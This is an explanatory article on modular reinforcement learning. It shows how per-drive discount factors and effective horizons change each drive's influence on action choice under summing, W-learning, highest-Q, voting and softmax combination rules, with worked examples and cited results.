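# How Discount Factors and Horizon Length Weight the Drives of a Modular Reinforcement Learning Agent

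## What are drives, discount factors and horizons in a modular agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. At each discrete time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and the next state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in every state. Most agents receive a single reward signal and learn a single estimate of how much future reward to expect. A modular agent receives several reward signals, learns a separate estimate for each, and combines the estimates to choose an action.

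*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses a small example, adapted from earlier work, in which a rabbit on a five-by-five grid must find food and avoid a wolf. One part of the agent learns about food and receives a reward of 1 for a meal and -0.1 for every step without one. Another part learns about the wolf and receives -1 when the wolf catches the rabbit and 0.1 for every other step. The two parts share one body, so together they must produce a single move at each step.

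### Return, discount factor and Q-value

Actions often pay off late, so an agent that looked only at the next reward would do badly. What it tries to maximize is the return, a sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

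Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. A meal worth 1 that is ten steps away adds 0.35 to the return with γ = 0.9 and 0.90 with γ = 0.99. At fifty steps away, it adds 0.005 and 0.61, so it contributes almost nothing to the first agent's return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, calls an agent with γ near zero short-sighted. It also gives a mathematical justification for keeping γ below 1. The return then stays finite even in a task that never ends, provided the rewards are bounded, and the standard methods for computing values have strong convergence guarantees.

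If the same reward r arrives at every step forever, the discounted sum is r/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, the rabbit's wolf module values an endless run of safe steps at 0.1/(1−0.9) = 1, the same size as the penalty for meeting the wolf once. The multiplier 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

The horizon 1/(1−γ) is rough because the weight declines gradually, with no cutoff at step 10 or step 100. The first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight at γ = 0.9, and the first hundred carry about 63% at γ = 0.99. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses a stricter definition, the number of steps after which only half of the total weight remains. This is ln 2/ln(1/γ), or about 7 steps for γ = 0.9 and 69 for γ = 0.99. For discount factors near 1, this half-weight horizon is always close to 0.69 times 1/(1−γ),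 so both measures give similar comparisons between drives.

To choose among actions, the agent needs a value for each one. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected return from taking that action and then following a stated policy. It therefore depends on what the agent is assumed to do afterward. For example, a step toward the food is worth much more if the rabbit goes on to eat it than if the rabbit turns back at the next step. Two learners that assume different later behavior can give the same action different Q-values. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Only the differences between Q-values affect this choice, so adding 5 to all of them does not change it.

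### Discounting as a chance of survival

The arithmetic is less arbitrary if we read γ as the probability that the process continues at each step, with a probability of 1−γ that it ends for good. The chance that it lasts k more steps is then γᵏ. Even if the agent doesn't discount, a reward k steps away is worth γᵏ times its face value on average, the same as with discounting. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) works this out and applies it to industrial plant. If a controller acts once an hour, and the plant has a 70% chance of running for 20 years, the matching γ is about 0.999998.

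On this reading, the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is an average lifetime because it equals the expected number of rewards the agent collects before the process stops. For the plant, that is about 491,000 hours, or 56 years. An agent with γ = 0.9 behaves as though the process had a 10% chance of stopping at each step, and one with γ = 0.99 as though the chance were 1%.

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) point out that a single fixed γ corresponds to a belief that the environment carries a known and constant risk, which they consider a strong assumption. The risk can also vary. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies γ by a second continuation probability, based on the agent's safety violations, so the discount depends on the state and the action.

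Designers often choose γ for other reasons. Fedus and colleagues note that its size affects how stable learning is, and that researchers have come to treat it as another training setting to tune. Even when γ is chosen to keep training stable, it still determines how far ahead the agent looks.

### Splitting the reward into drives

Many reward functions are already sums. In Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which the agent must land a spacecraft, the reward adds up a bonus for landing, penalties for crashing and for running the engines, and smaller terms for staying upright and approaching the pad slowly. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) took such environments and gave the learner each term separately, without changing the total.

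A drive is one such reward component together with the value function learned for it, and a module is the learner that estimates those values. At each step, every module produces a Q-value for every available action. The agent adds up the Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the rabbit's food module assigns 0.8 to north and 0.6 to east, while its wolf module assigns −0.5 and −0.1. The totals are 0.3 for north and 0.5 for east, so the rabbit goes east, although the food module alone would have sent it north. Summing is the usual way to combine modules, but other rules are possible.

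Designers split an agent into modules largely because the modules are easier to learn than the whole task. Simpkins and Isbell count 25³ = 15,625 states in the rabbit's world, since the rabbit, food and wolf can each be in any of 25 cells. The food module doesn't need the wolf's position, and the wolf module doesn't need the food's, so each has only 25² = 625 states.

Two groups published versions of this design in 2003. Sprague and Ballard's algorithm, GM-Sarsa(0), treats the sub-goals as separate decision problems that must share actions, and learns each sub-goal's values in the context of the whole task. Earlier methods found the best policy for each sub-goal in isolation and then merged the results, but policies optimized separately may work badly together. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, described subagents that each have their own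 reward and send their Q-values to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the largest sum. Simpkins and Isbell treat the two algorithms as equivalent.

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) revived this design with deep learning. It gave one neural network several outputs, or "heads", one per reward component. The heads share the network's lower layers, and a fixed final layer adds them up. Any reward function can be divided in infinitely many ways, and the paper recommends making each part depend on only a few features of the state. In one test, an agent had to collect five fruits placed at random among ten possible spots on a ten-by-ten grid, and the network had one head for each spot. It did clearly better than a conventional learner that trained the identical network on the single total reward. The paper also applied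 the architecture to the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with a drive for every pellet, fruit and ghost.

A designer who thinks one drive is more important than another can multiply its reward, and so its Q-values, by a number called the drive's explicit weight. This weight needs to be chosen carefully. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's reward by ten, as might happen if two programmers wrote the modules separately, the summing agent settled at a lower score. Both modules used γ = 0.9, so the change in reward scale alone caused the drop.

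### When adding Q-values is exact

Adding up separate estimates may look like a rough compromise between modules, but under certain conditions it involves no approximation at all. Let the total reward be a weighted sum of components, R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ, and let the agent follow some policy π. If every module uses the same γ and evaluates the same π, then for every state s and action a:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

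The left side is the Q-value that a single learner would assign if it received the total reward. The proof starts from the return of the total reward, to which each step t contributes γᵗ(w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ). Grouping these terms by component gives w₁ times the discounted sum of R₁, plus w₂ times the discounted sum of R₂, and so on. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so each piece becomes that module's Q-value times its weight. The drives don't have to be independent, and each component can depend on the state in any way. MacGlashan and colleagues note that because the weights sit outside the modules, a designer can change them and re-evaluate the current policy without training the modules to predict anything new.

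Whether an agent meets the condition about the policy depends on its learning algorithm. Sarsa, the method behind GM-Sarsa(0), updates a module toward its reward plus γ times its Q-value for the action that the agent takes next. Q-learning instead uses the action with the module's highest Q-value. Under Q-learning, the food module therefore values each move as if the rabbit would only pursue food from then on, and the wolf module as if the rabbit would only flee. Russell and Zimdars show that Sarsa modules lead to the best overall policy and that local Q-learning does not.

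The basic version of the Hybrid Reward Architecture uses the Q-learning update. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper on walking robots, objects that each head then follows its own policy and ignores the other components. Adding up the heads' optimal values usually overestimates what the agent can achieve, and never underestimates it, because no drive can get more from a shared policy than from the one that suits it best. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that their sum generally differs from the true optimum, but they wanted faster learning and accepted a good policy instead of an optimal one. They also tried having every head evaluate a policy of random moves. The heads' values then add up exactly to the value of the total reward, but for a policy nobody would want to use. Surprisingly, this version gave their best results on the fruit task.

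The condition about γ is the one that matters for horizons. If the two drives have separate discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, a reward t steps away counts for w₁γ₁ᵗ if it belongs to the first drive and w₂γ₂ᵗ if it belongs to the second. The agent can still add the modules' Q-values, and if they all evaluate one policy, the total is still the expected sum of the two differently discounted returns. But because there is no common γᵗ to factor out, the total is in general no longer the Q-value of the weighted sum of the rewards.

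Adjusting the explicit weights can't fix this. If two drives have equal weights and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, they count the same for immediate rewards, but the drive with the higher discount factor counts 1.1 times as much for rewards one step away, 2.6 times as much at ten steps and 117 times as much at fifty. A constant multiplier can cancel this ratio at only one delay. Under the survival reading, these discount factors correspond to a 1% and a 10% chance that the process ends at each step, even though both drives belong to a single agent that either continues or doesn't.

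So the horizon influences the choice separately from the weights, even if nobody intended it. Some existing agents use separate discount factors for different rewards. Fedus and colleagues mention a 2015 paper by Edwards, Littman and Isbell that split a reward into components, each with its own discount factor. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) used separate value heads for the environment's reward and an exploration bonus, and tested different discount factors for the two.

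### A patient drive and an impatient drive

The simplest case has two drives, each with an explicit weight of 1. The patient drive receives a reward of 0.1 at every step and has γ = 0.99. The impatient drive receives 0.5 at every step, five times as much, and has γ = 0.9. If both drives had the same discount factor, their returns would keep that ratio. The returns would be 1 and 5 with γ = 0.9, and 10 and 50 with γ = 0.99.

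With their own discount factors, the formula for steady reward gives:

- patient drive: 0.1/(1−0.99) = 10
- impatient drive: 0.5/(1−0.9) = 5

The patient drive's return is twice the impatient drive's, even though each of its rewards is a fifth the size and its weight is no larger. This return builds up slowly. The first ten rewards contribute only 0.96, against 3.26 for the impatient drive, and the patient drive's running total doesn't pull ahead until the 69th reward. By then the impatient drive has almost nothing left to add, while half of the patient drive's return is still to come.

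## How much weight does a longer horizon give a drive?

In an agent that sums Q-values, the patient drive may have no influence on the choice of action, even though its return of 10 is twice the impatient drive's 5. Suppose the agent is choosing between north and east, and both streams of reward continue whichever way it goes. The patient drive then adds 10 to the total for each direction and the impatient drive adds 5 to each, so neither affects the choice.

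A drive influences the choice through its action gap, the difference between its Q-values for two actions in the same state. With two modules and explicit weights w₁ and w₂, the totals for north and east differ by

Q(north) − Q(east) = w₁[Q₁(north) − Q₁(east)] + w₂[Q₂(north) − Q₂(east)]

The agent goes north if the result is positive. A constant added to all of one module's Q-values cancels inside that module's bracket, however large it is. (Rules that compare whole returns, such as obeying the module with the highest Q-value, behave differently.)

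The same two drives can therefore carry very different weight in different choices. If going east shuts off both reward streams for good, the patient drive loses 10 and the impatient drive loses 5, so the patient drive counts twice as much. If going east only interrupts both streams for one step, the patient drive loses 0.1 and the impatient drive loses 0.5, so the impatient drive counts five times as much, even though the returns from uninterrupted reward are still 10 and 5.

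In trained agents, the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions can be a tiny fraction of the return. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports measurements from an agent trained on the Atari game Seaquest. Across the states the agent visited, the average state value was about 15 and the average gap was about 0.04, less than 0.3% of that value. In the driving game Enduro, steering left or right matters only when a collision is close. The paper's dueling network estimates the state's value in one branch and each action's advantage, its Q-value minus the state's value, in another. The agent needs only the advantages to choose an action.

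### The gap for four kinds of consequence

How γ changes the gap between two actions' values depends on what those actions lead to. The calculations below are original and use the definition of the return, not results from a published experiment. They compare γ = 0.99 with γ = 0.9 at equal rewards and equal explicit weights, assuming that after the first action the agent always chooses the best action for the drive.

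One action brings an immediate reward of 1, the other brings nothing, and the future is the same either way. Discounting doesn't reduce an immediate reward, so the gap between the two actions' values is 1 for both drives.

**A delayed reward.** One action leads to a reward of 1 after k steps, and the other forfeits it. The gap is γᵏ.

If one action raises the reward by δ over another at this step and every later one, the formula for steady reward gives a gap in value of δ/(1−γ) between them.

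If a goal worth 1 is d steps away, going straight to it gives a return of γᵈ. A recoverable step in the wrong direction uses up one step and leaves the goal d+1 steps away, so the agent arrives after d+2 steps and the return is γᵈ⁺². The wrong step therefore reduces the return by γᵈ − γᵈ⁺², or γᵈ(1−γ²).

| Consequence | Gap | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 | Drive with the larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 now, no later effect | 1 | 1 | 1 | Equal |
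| Reward of 1 after 10 steps, or never | γ¹⁰ | 0.904 | 0.349 | Patient, 2.6 times |
| Reward of 1 after 50 steps, or never | γ⁵⁰ | 0.605 | 0.005 | Patient, 117 times |
| Lasting change of 0.1 a step | 0.1/(1−γ) | 10 | 1 | Patient, 10 times |
| Wrong step, goal 5 steps away | γ⁵(1−γ²) | 0.019 | 0.112 | Impatient, 5.9 times |
| Wrong step, goal 24 steps away | γ²⁴(1−γ²) | 0.0156 | 0.0152 | Almost equal |
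| Wrong step, goal 50 steps away | γ⁵⁰(1−γ²) | 0.0120 | 0.0010 | Patient, 12 times |

The 10 to 1 ratio holds only if the change is permanent. If the change lasts ten steps, the gaps are 9.6δ and 6.5δ, a ratio of only about 1.5 to 1. If it lasts a hundred steps, they are 63δ and 10δ, or about 6 to 1.

The wrong step is the only case in which a longer horizon can weaken a drive. Its gap is the product of γᵈ, the present value of the goal, and 1−γ², the share of that value lost to a two-step delay. The first factor is always larger for the patient drive, but the second is 2% for the patient drive and 19% for the impatient one. When the goal is near, its present value is high for both drives, so the second factor dominates and the impatient drive has the larger gap.

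Suppose the patient drive's goal is five steps north and the impatient drive's goal is five steps south. The patient drive's Q-values are 0.951 for north and 0.932 for south, and the impatient drive's are 0.478 and 0.590. The patient drive has the higher Q-value for both actions, but the totals are 1.43 for north and 1.52 for south, so the agent goes south. The patient drive would need an explicit weight of about 5.9 to make the totals equal. If both goals were fifty steps away, the agent would go north even without that weight.

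### Where the order reverses

Dividing the patient drive's gap for a wrong step by the impatient drive's gives

(0.99/0.9)ᵈ × (0.0199/0.19) = 1.1ᵈ × 0.105

This ratio reaches 1 when d is about 23.7. The impatient drive therefore has the larger gap for goals up to 23 steps away, and the patient drive has the larger gap from 24 steps on.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) includes a navigation example with gaps of the same form. For a fruit two steps away, the Q-value is γ if the agent moves toward it and γ³ if it moves away, a gap of γ(1−γ²). The paper's convention applies one fewer factor of γ to the reward on arrival, which would move the reversal one step farther out.

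The reversal also depends on how long a delay the mistake causes. If a wrong action delays arrival by m steps, the gap is γᵈ(1−γᵐ). The order reverses at a distance of about 20 for a 10-step delay and about 10 for a 50-step delay. As m grows without limit, the gap approaches γᵈ, the same as when a wrong action loses the reward entirely, and the patient drive then has the larger gap at every distance. The horizon's effect therefore changes gradually as mistakes become less recoverable.

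For a goal d steps away, the gap for a single wrong step is largest when γ² = d/(d+2), which comes from setting the derivative of γᵈ(1−γ²) to zero. At 5 steps, this gives a γ of 0.845 and an effective horizon of 6.5. At 100 steps, it gives a γ of 0.990 and a horizon of 101.5. Lengthening a drive's horizon therefore strengthens its pull toward a goal until the horizon is slightly longer than the distance to the goal, and weakens it after that.

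A long horizon strengthens a drive when the consequences are lasting, irreversible or distant, and weakens it when they are recoverable delays in reaching a nearby goal. No single multiplier can describe this effect, because the same pair of discount factors favors the patient drive by 117 to 1 in one row of the table and the impatient drive by 5.9 to 1 in another.

All this assumes, as a Q-learning module does, that the agent turns straight back after a wrong step. A Sarsa module's values also reflect the agent's detours for other drives. If those detours delay reaching the drive's goal, the relevant delay is the actual arrival time, which may be well over 24 steps even when the goal is only five steps away.

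### One mistake or many

A gap measures only the return lost by departing from the best action once and behaving well afterwards. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating brings a reward of 1, but half the time it also leads to a permanently bad state. The rewards are set so that abstaining is better by a small amount, ε. The Q-value for eating assumes that the agent eats once and always abstains after that. An agent that eats at every opportunity loses ε/(1−γ/2), which is almost 2ε when γ is close to 1. An estimate that is off by ε can be enough to make the agent follow this policy, which is the worst one.

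The difference between making one wrong step and never arriving is much larger for the patient drive. When its goal is five steps away, one wrong step loses 0.019 of value, twenty-five wrong steps in a row followed by a return to the goal lose 0.376, and never arriving loses 0.951. The loss from a single wrong step never exceeds 0.02 and shrinks slightly as the goal gets farther away. A summing agent can therefore lose nearly all of the patient drive's value through a series of steps that each lose very little.

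Finer time steps have a similar effect. If a designer makes each step a tenth as long and keeps the horizon the same in seconds, a γ of 0.9 becomes about 0.99. One wrong step then reduces the goal's value by 2% instead of 19%. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) explains that Q-values stop depending on the action as the step length approaches zero. According to *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the gap between actions' Q-values shrinks in proportion to the step length. Dividing each action's advantage by the step length, a remedy that goes back to Leemon Baird's work in the 1990s, keeps the gap at a constant size. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) still describes a choice between methods that fit ordinary step-by-step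 data but lose the gap, and methods that keep the gap but need a more complicated learning procedure.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the problem on a simulated bicycle that an agent must balance and ride to a goal a kilometer away. Each step lasts a hundredth of a second, and a successful ride usually takes at least 50,000 steps. With the standard update, the early policies circled the goal forever. When Bellemare and colleagues changed the update to widen the gaps while preserving the best action, the agent soon reached the goal. On 60 Atari games, one of their gap-widening updates scored significantly better than the standard update on 37 and worse on one.

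Wider gaps between action values are harmless for a single learner as long as the best action stays the same. In an agent that sums its modules' values, widening one module's gaps would have much the same effect as raising that module's explicit weight.

### How estimation error hides small gaps

An agent has only estimates of its Q-values. Suppose the patient drive's true values for two actions are 0.951 and 0.932. If the first estimate is 0.01 too low and the second is 0.01 too high, the estimates are 0.941 and 0.942, and the worse action has the higher estimate. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) proves that this can't happen if every error is smaller than half the gap between the true values, because the better action's estimate is then too low by less than half the gap and the other's is too high by less than half. To meet this condition with a goal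 five steps away, the patient drive's estimates must be accurate to within 0.009, and the impatient drive's to within 0.056. In a summing agent, the same condition applies to the total gap and the total error, so one module's errors can also reverse a preference that comes from another.

An agent loses little in a single state by confusing two actions of nearly equal value. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) shows that choosing the action with the highest estimated value loses at most twice the estimation error, and only where the margin between actions is small. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) reaches a similar bound, with a tighter version for problems with a clear gap. *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that a larger margin also makes the best action easier to learn. But these small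 losses add up if the agent makes the same mistake at every step.

The patient drive's estimates are also likely to be noisier. In *Separating value functions across time-scales*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019) note that a higher discount factor can increase the variance of the target the learner is trying to match. As a simple calculation, suppose every reward carries independent noise of the same size. The noise in the return is then 1/√(1−γ²) times as large, which is 7.1 times for γ = 0.99 and 2.3 times for γ = 0.9. With a goal five steps away, the patient drive's gap is a sixth as large as that of the drive with γ = 0.9, and its noise is three times as large. An agent that estimated Q-values by averaging sampled returns would need more than 300 times as many samples to detect the patient drive's gap equally well.

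For a permanent change, however, the patient drive's gap is ten times as large and its noise only three times as large, so the difference between the actions is easier to detect. In these examples, noise therefore adds to the pattern in the table. The patient drive is weaker and less reliable on small delays, but stronger and more reliable on permanent changes.

Q-learning doesn't average whole returns, but it can also learn very slowly at high γ. According to *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020), its mean squared error after n updates can fall as slowly as 1/n^(2(1−γ)) under standard schedules for the step size (how far each update moves an estimate). At that rate, halving the error takes 32 times as many updates for γ = 0.9 and about 10¹⁵ times as many for γ = 0.99. This slow case isn't typical, and the paper offers a variant, relative Q-learning, that large discount factors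 don't slow down.

Q-learning also failed to converge at γ = 0.99 in two other experiments. In a simulation in *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* (2026), it had not converged after 20,000 iterations with one common step-size schedule. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) used a seven-state problem designed to make learning unstable. The estimates converged at γ = 0.95 and diverged at γ = 0.99, although reducing random exploration restored stability at the higher value.

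### Why low discount factors can also fail

Short horizons also cause trouble, since agents with low discount factors often learn badly when rewards are rare. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) tested whether small gaps explain this and concluded that they don't, even though the gaps can be tiny. Fifty steps from a goal, the impatient drive's gap for a wrong step is only 0.001.

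They start from the fact that designers often care about an undiscounted total, such as a game score, and use γ only to make learning manageable. The best γ then depends on the task. They built three small tasks and scored each over 12 steps:

- In the first, the agent had to accept a small penalty to reach a large reward later, and a high γ was best.
- In the second, a high γ sent the agent to a large reward first, which left too little time to collect a smaller one. A low γ was best.
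- In the third, wind pushed the agent off course 40% of the time, and an intermediate γ was best.

A low discount factor can therefore be useful, if the agent can learn with it. To study learning separately, the paper uses a chain of 50 states with an exit at each end. Going left is the best action in every state for every γ, so any failure must come from the learning process. The learner updates every state and action in repeated sweeps, which removes any effect of exploration. One version stores a separate value for each state, and the others use features that each cover 2, 3 or 5 neighboring states.

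The learner did well at every discount factor γ when states had separate values, but when states shared features, its final performance dropped sharply once γ fell below a threshold. This threshold was higher when each feature covered more states.

The next test multiplied all rewards by 100, which made every gap 100 times larger and should have helped if small gaps were the problem. Another test added 100 to every Q-value, which made the gaps much smaller relative to the values and should have hurt if relative size were the problem. Neither change made a significant difference.

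Van Seijen and colleagues propose instead that low discount factors fail because the gaps vary too much from state to state. The wrong-step formula can be applied to a simplified chain where only the left exit gives a reward and every move succeeds. For γ = 0.9, the gap one step from the exit is 157 times the gap at 49 steps, but for γ = 0.99 it is only 1.6 times as large. A learner that minimizes squared error may have errors of similar size everywhere, when it needs far smaller ones in the distant states. Van Seijen and colleagues offer this as a possible mechanism and call for further experiments.

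They solve this by learning the logarithm of each value. Since ln γᵈ − ln γᵈ⁺² = −2 ln γ, the gap for a wrong step is then the same at every distance. The full mapping turns each value x into c·ln(x + γᵏ) + b, where c and b scale and shift the result. The term γᵏ sets the smallest value the learner can represent accurately, roughly the value of a reward of 1 received k steps away. Logarithms don't work for negative numbers, so the agent learns separate values for positive and negative rewards. Averaging the logarithms of random outcomes would also give values that are too low, so the method does part of the averaging before taking the logarithm. With these changes, the learner solved the chain problem across the range of discount factors.

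The paper applied the method to DQN, a neural network that learns Q-values from Atari screens, and compared the new version, LogDQN, with the original on 55 games. When tuned on six games, DQN did best with γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, and LogDQN did best with γ = 0.96, an effective horizon of 25 steps.

The authors report strong performance at the lower setting, but they doubt that a better match between the discounted objective and the game score fully explains it. Much lower values, such as 0.5 and 0.1, didn't improve the results. The tuning was also imperfect, because it used an earlier version of LogDQN that didn't account for randomness in the game, and the authors had no time to repeat it.

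Despite these results, small gaps can still be a problem in a modular agent. Making every reward 100 times larger increases both the estimation errors and the gaps they could obscure. But a summing agent compares one drive's gap with another's, so increasing only one drive's reward changes the outcome. The logarithmic mapping doesn't make the drives more equal, because LogDQN converts its positive and negative values back to the ordinary scale before combining them. The mapping affects how well the agent learns the gaps, but not their true sizes.

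In *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) extended the method to any number of reward components, each with its own mapping and weight. Their convergence proof requires all components to share one γ, so it doesn't cover drives with different horizons. They also explain that the logarithm works poorly in games such as Skiing, where rewards arrive at every step, because it compresses large returns so much that the agent becomes insensitive to differences between them. Their revised version uses a logarithm for small values and a straight line for larger ones. Across the 55 games, it generally did better than the worse of DQN and LogDQN and was competitive with the better.

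They also warn that when one component has a large weight, even a small error in its estimates can overshadow the other components. This limits how much a designer gains by giving the patient drive a weight of 5.9 to match the impatient drive five steps from their goals. The weight multiplies the patient drive's errors as well as its gap, so the preference is just as hard to detect as before, and the extra noise now affects every choice the agent makes.

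## How does the rule for combining drives change the effect?

A summing agent responds only to action gaps. Other combination rules compare other quantities, so they can favor the opposite drive even with the same two discount factors.

In the two-drive example, suppose that going north brings the patient drive its reward of 0.1 for this step, and going east brings the impatient drive its 0.5. Each direction brings the other drive nothing, and the choice has no effect on the future. A Q-learning module assumes that the agent will follow its preferences from the next step on, so the patient module still expects 9.9 from later rewards and the impatient module 4.5:

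| | North | East |
|---|---|---|
| Patient drive (γ = 0.99) | 10 | 9.9 |
| Impatient drive (γ = 0.9) | 4.5 | 5 |
| Total | 14.5 | 14.9 |

A summing agent goes east, because the impatient drive's gap of 0.5 outweighs the patient drive's gap of 0.1. Both gaps are immediate rewards, so the agent would make the same choice with any discount factors. If the agent faces this choice at every step, the patient drive never gets a reward.

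An agent that follows the module with the highest Q-value compares 10 with 5 and always goes north. Later rewards that this choice doesn't affect make up 9.9 of the patient drive's 10. If both modules used γ = 0.9, the returns would be 1 and 5, and the agent would always go east. Under this rule, a long horizon can give a drive control even when the choice barely affects that drive's return.

The result also depends on how the modules learn. Sarsa modules learn from the actions the agent takes, so a module whose preferred action is never taken learns low Q-values. If the agent always goes north, the impatient module's highest Q-value falls to 0.5, while the patient module's stays at 10. If the agent always goes east, the patient module's highest Q-value falls to 0.1, while the impatient module's stays at 5. Both patterns sustain themselves under the highest-value rule, so whichever drive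 gains control early can keep it.

### Bidding the expected loss

Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that modules should compete according to what they stand to lose. In his method, W-learning, each module proposes its favorite action with a bid, W, and the agent follows the highest bid. Bids start at zero or below. After each step, every module that lost the competition moves its bid toward

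Q(s, a) − [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here a is the action the module proposed, while r and s′ are the reward and next state that the winner's action produced. The maximum is over the actions b available in s′. The first term is the module's expected return from its own action, and the bracketed term is its expected return after the agent took a different action. The winner's bid is not updated, because its expected loss is zero and updates would lower the bid until another module took over. The competition ends when no other module's loss exceeds the winning bid.

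A module's bid is the action gap between its favorite action and the winning module's. In the two-drive example, the impatient module bids 0.5 and the patient module bids 0.1, so the agent goes east. If the goals are in opposite directions, each module bids its action gap for a step in the wrong direction, so the impatient module wins when the goals are five steps away and the patient module wins when they are fifty steps away. Because a bid is an action gap, it measures only what the module loses when the agent ignores it for one step, even if the agent ignores it repeatedly.

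With two modules, W-learning and summing always agree on which of the two favorite actions is better, because both compare how much each module would lose if the other's favorite were taken. They can disagree when there is a third action. Suppose going northeast would give each drive 90% of its reward. Summing selects northeast, since 0.09 + 0.45 = 0.54 is more than the 0.5 from going east, but W-learning never selects it because it is neither module's favorite.

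Adding modules can also make the two rules choose different actions. Suppose going east would end one patient drive's rewards for good, a loss of 10, and going north would end the rewards of three impatient drives, a loss of 5 each. A summing agent goes east to avoid the larger total loss of 15, but a W-learning agent goes north to avoid the largest individual loss of 10. Humphrys expected summing to have this weakness when there are many modules, since the majority can overrule one that faces an irreversible loss. He described summing but did not test it.

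He tested six other methods on a simulated house robot that had to put out fires, pick up dirt, follow strangers, stay out of the family's way and return to its plug. Every learner used a discount factor of γ = 0.6, which gives an effective horizon of 2.5 steps.

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One Q-learner for the whole task | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program with fixed priorities | 8.6 |
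| W-learning, bids based on each module's own senses | 13.4 |
| Learned switch that picks a module | 13.6 |
| W-learning, bids based on the full state | 14.9 |
| Highest Q-value | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 |

Negotiated W-learning calculates the losses directly from the modules' Q-values instead of learning them by trial and error. This takes an average of 2.3 rounds of bidding per step.

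The highest-value rule did well here, although it ignores what each module has at stake. However, a genetic algorithm tuned the reward sizes separately for that rule and for each version of W-learning, so it could correct for a rule's bias. The family-avoidance module received its reward at every step when no family member was in the way. Its best reward was between 0.21 and 0.74 under the three versions of W-learning, but only 0.08 under the highest-value rule. A steady reward of 0.74 is worth 1.85 at γ = 0.6, enough to beat a module that expects a single reward of 1, even with no family in sight. The search may have reduced this reward to keep the module from taking over. At γ = 0.99, even 0.08 per step would be worth 8. Humphrys did not vary γ, so his scores don't show how the rules would compare at longer horizons.

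### Votes and probabilities

Another option is to ignore the size of the Q-values, so that neither the patient drive's larger return nor the impatient drive's larger gap counts. If each module has one vote, the two-drive example ends in a tie. Ranking the actions doesn't break the tie. With northeast as a third option and 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, all three directions get 2 points, even though northeast gives each drive nearly as much value as its top-ranked direction.

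The horizon still affects how each module votes. Suppose a module can get a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 after ten steps. The later reward is worth 0.70 at γ = 0.9 and 1.81 at γ = 0.99, so a module with γ = 0.9 votes to take the reward now and one with γ = 0.99 votes to wait. Counting the votes doesn't change either module's choice. But if a module has only one goal and its moves always succeed, it votes for the shortest route at any γ above 0, so voting removes the effect of the horizon completely.

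A softmax policy keeps some information about the size of the differences between Q-values. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature. At a low temperature, each module nearly always picks its best action, and at a high temperature it picks almost at random. The agent can then average the modules' probabilities. With τ = 0.1 in the two-drive example, the patient module gives north a probability of 73% and east 27%, while the impatient module gives east 99%, so the average for east is 63%.

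As with summing, only the gaps between a module's action values matter. Making them ten times larger has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. The patient module therefore behaves as if its temperature were ten times lower than the impatient module's when an action would cause a lasting change, but about six times higher when an action would be a wrong step and the goal is five steps away.

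Averaging also limits how much the horizon can matter. With two equally weighted modules, neither can contribute more than half of the total probability, so a gap that is 117 times larger doesn't give a module 117 times the influence. At very low temperatures, each module puts almost all of its probability on its highest-valued action, and the agent chooses between the two modules' actions with about equal probability. If the agent instead multiplies the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, the exponents add, and the result is a softmax policy based on the summed Q-values.

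### The case against an ideal rule

Each of these rules has an obvious weakness. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argued that no rule can avoid every such weakness when modules have incomparable rewards. As Simpkins and Isbell summarize the argument, a good rule should have five properties:

- Universality: it works for any possible set of modules.
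- Unanimity: if every module prefers the same action, the agent takes it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: preferences between two actions don't depend on whether a third is available.
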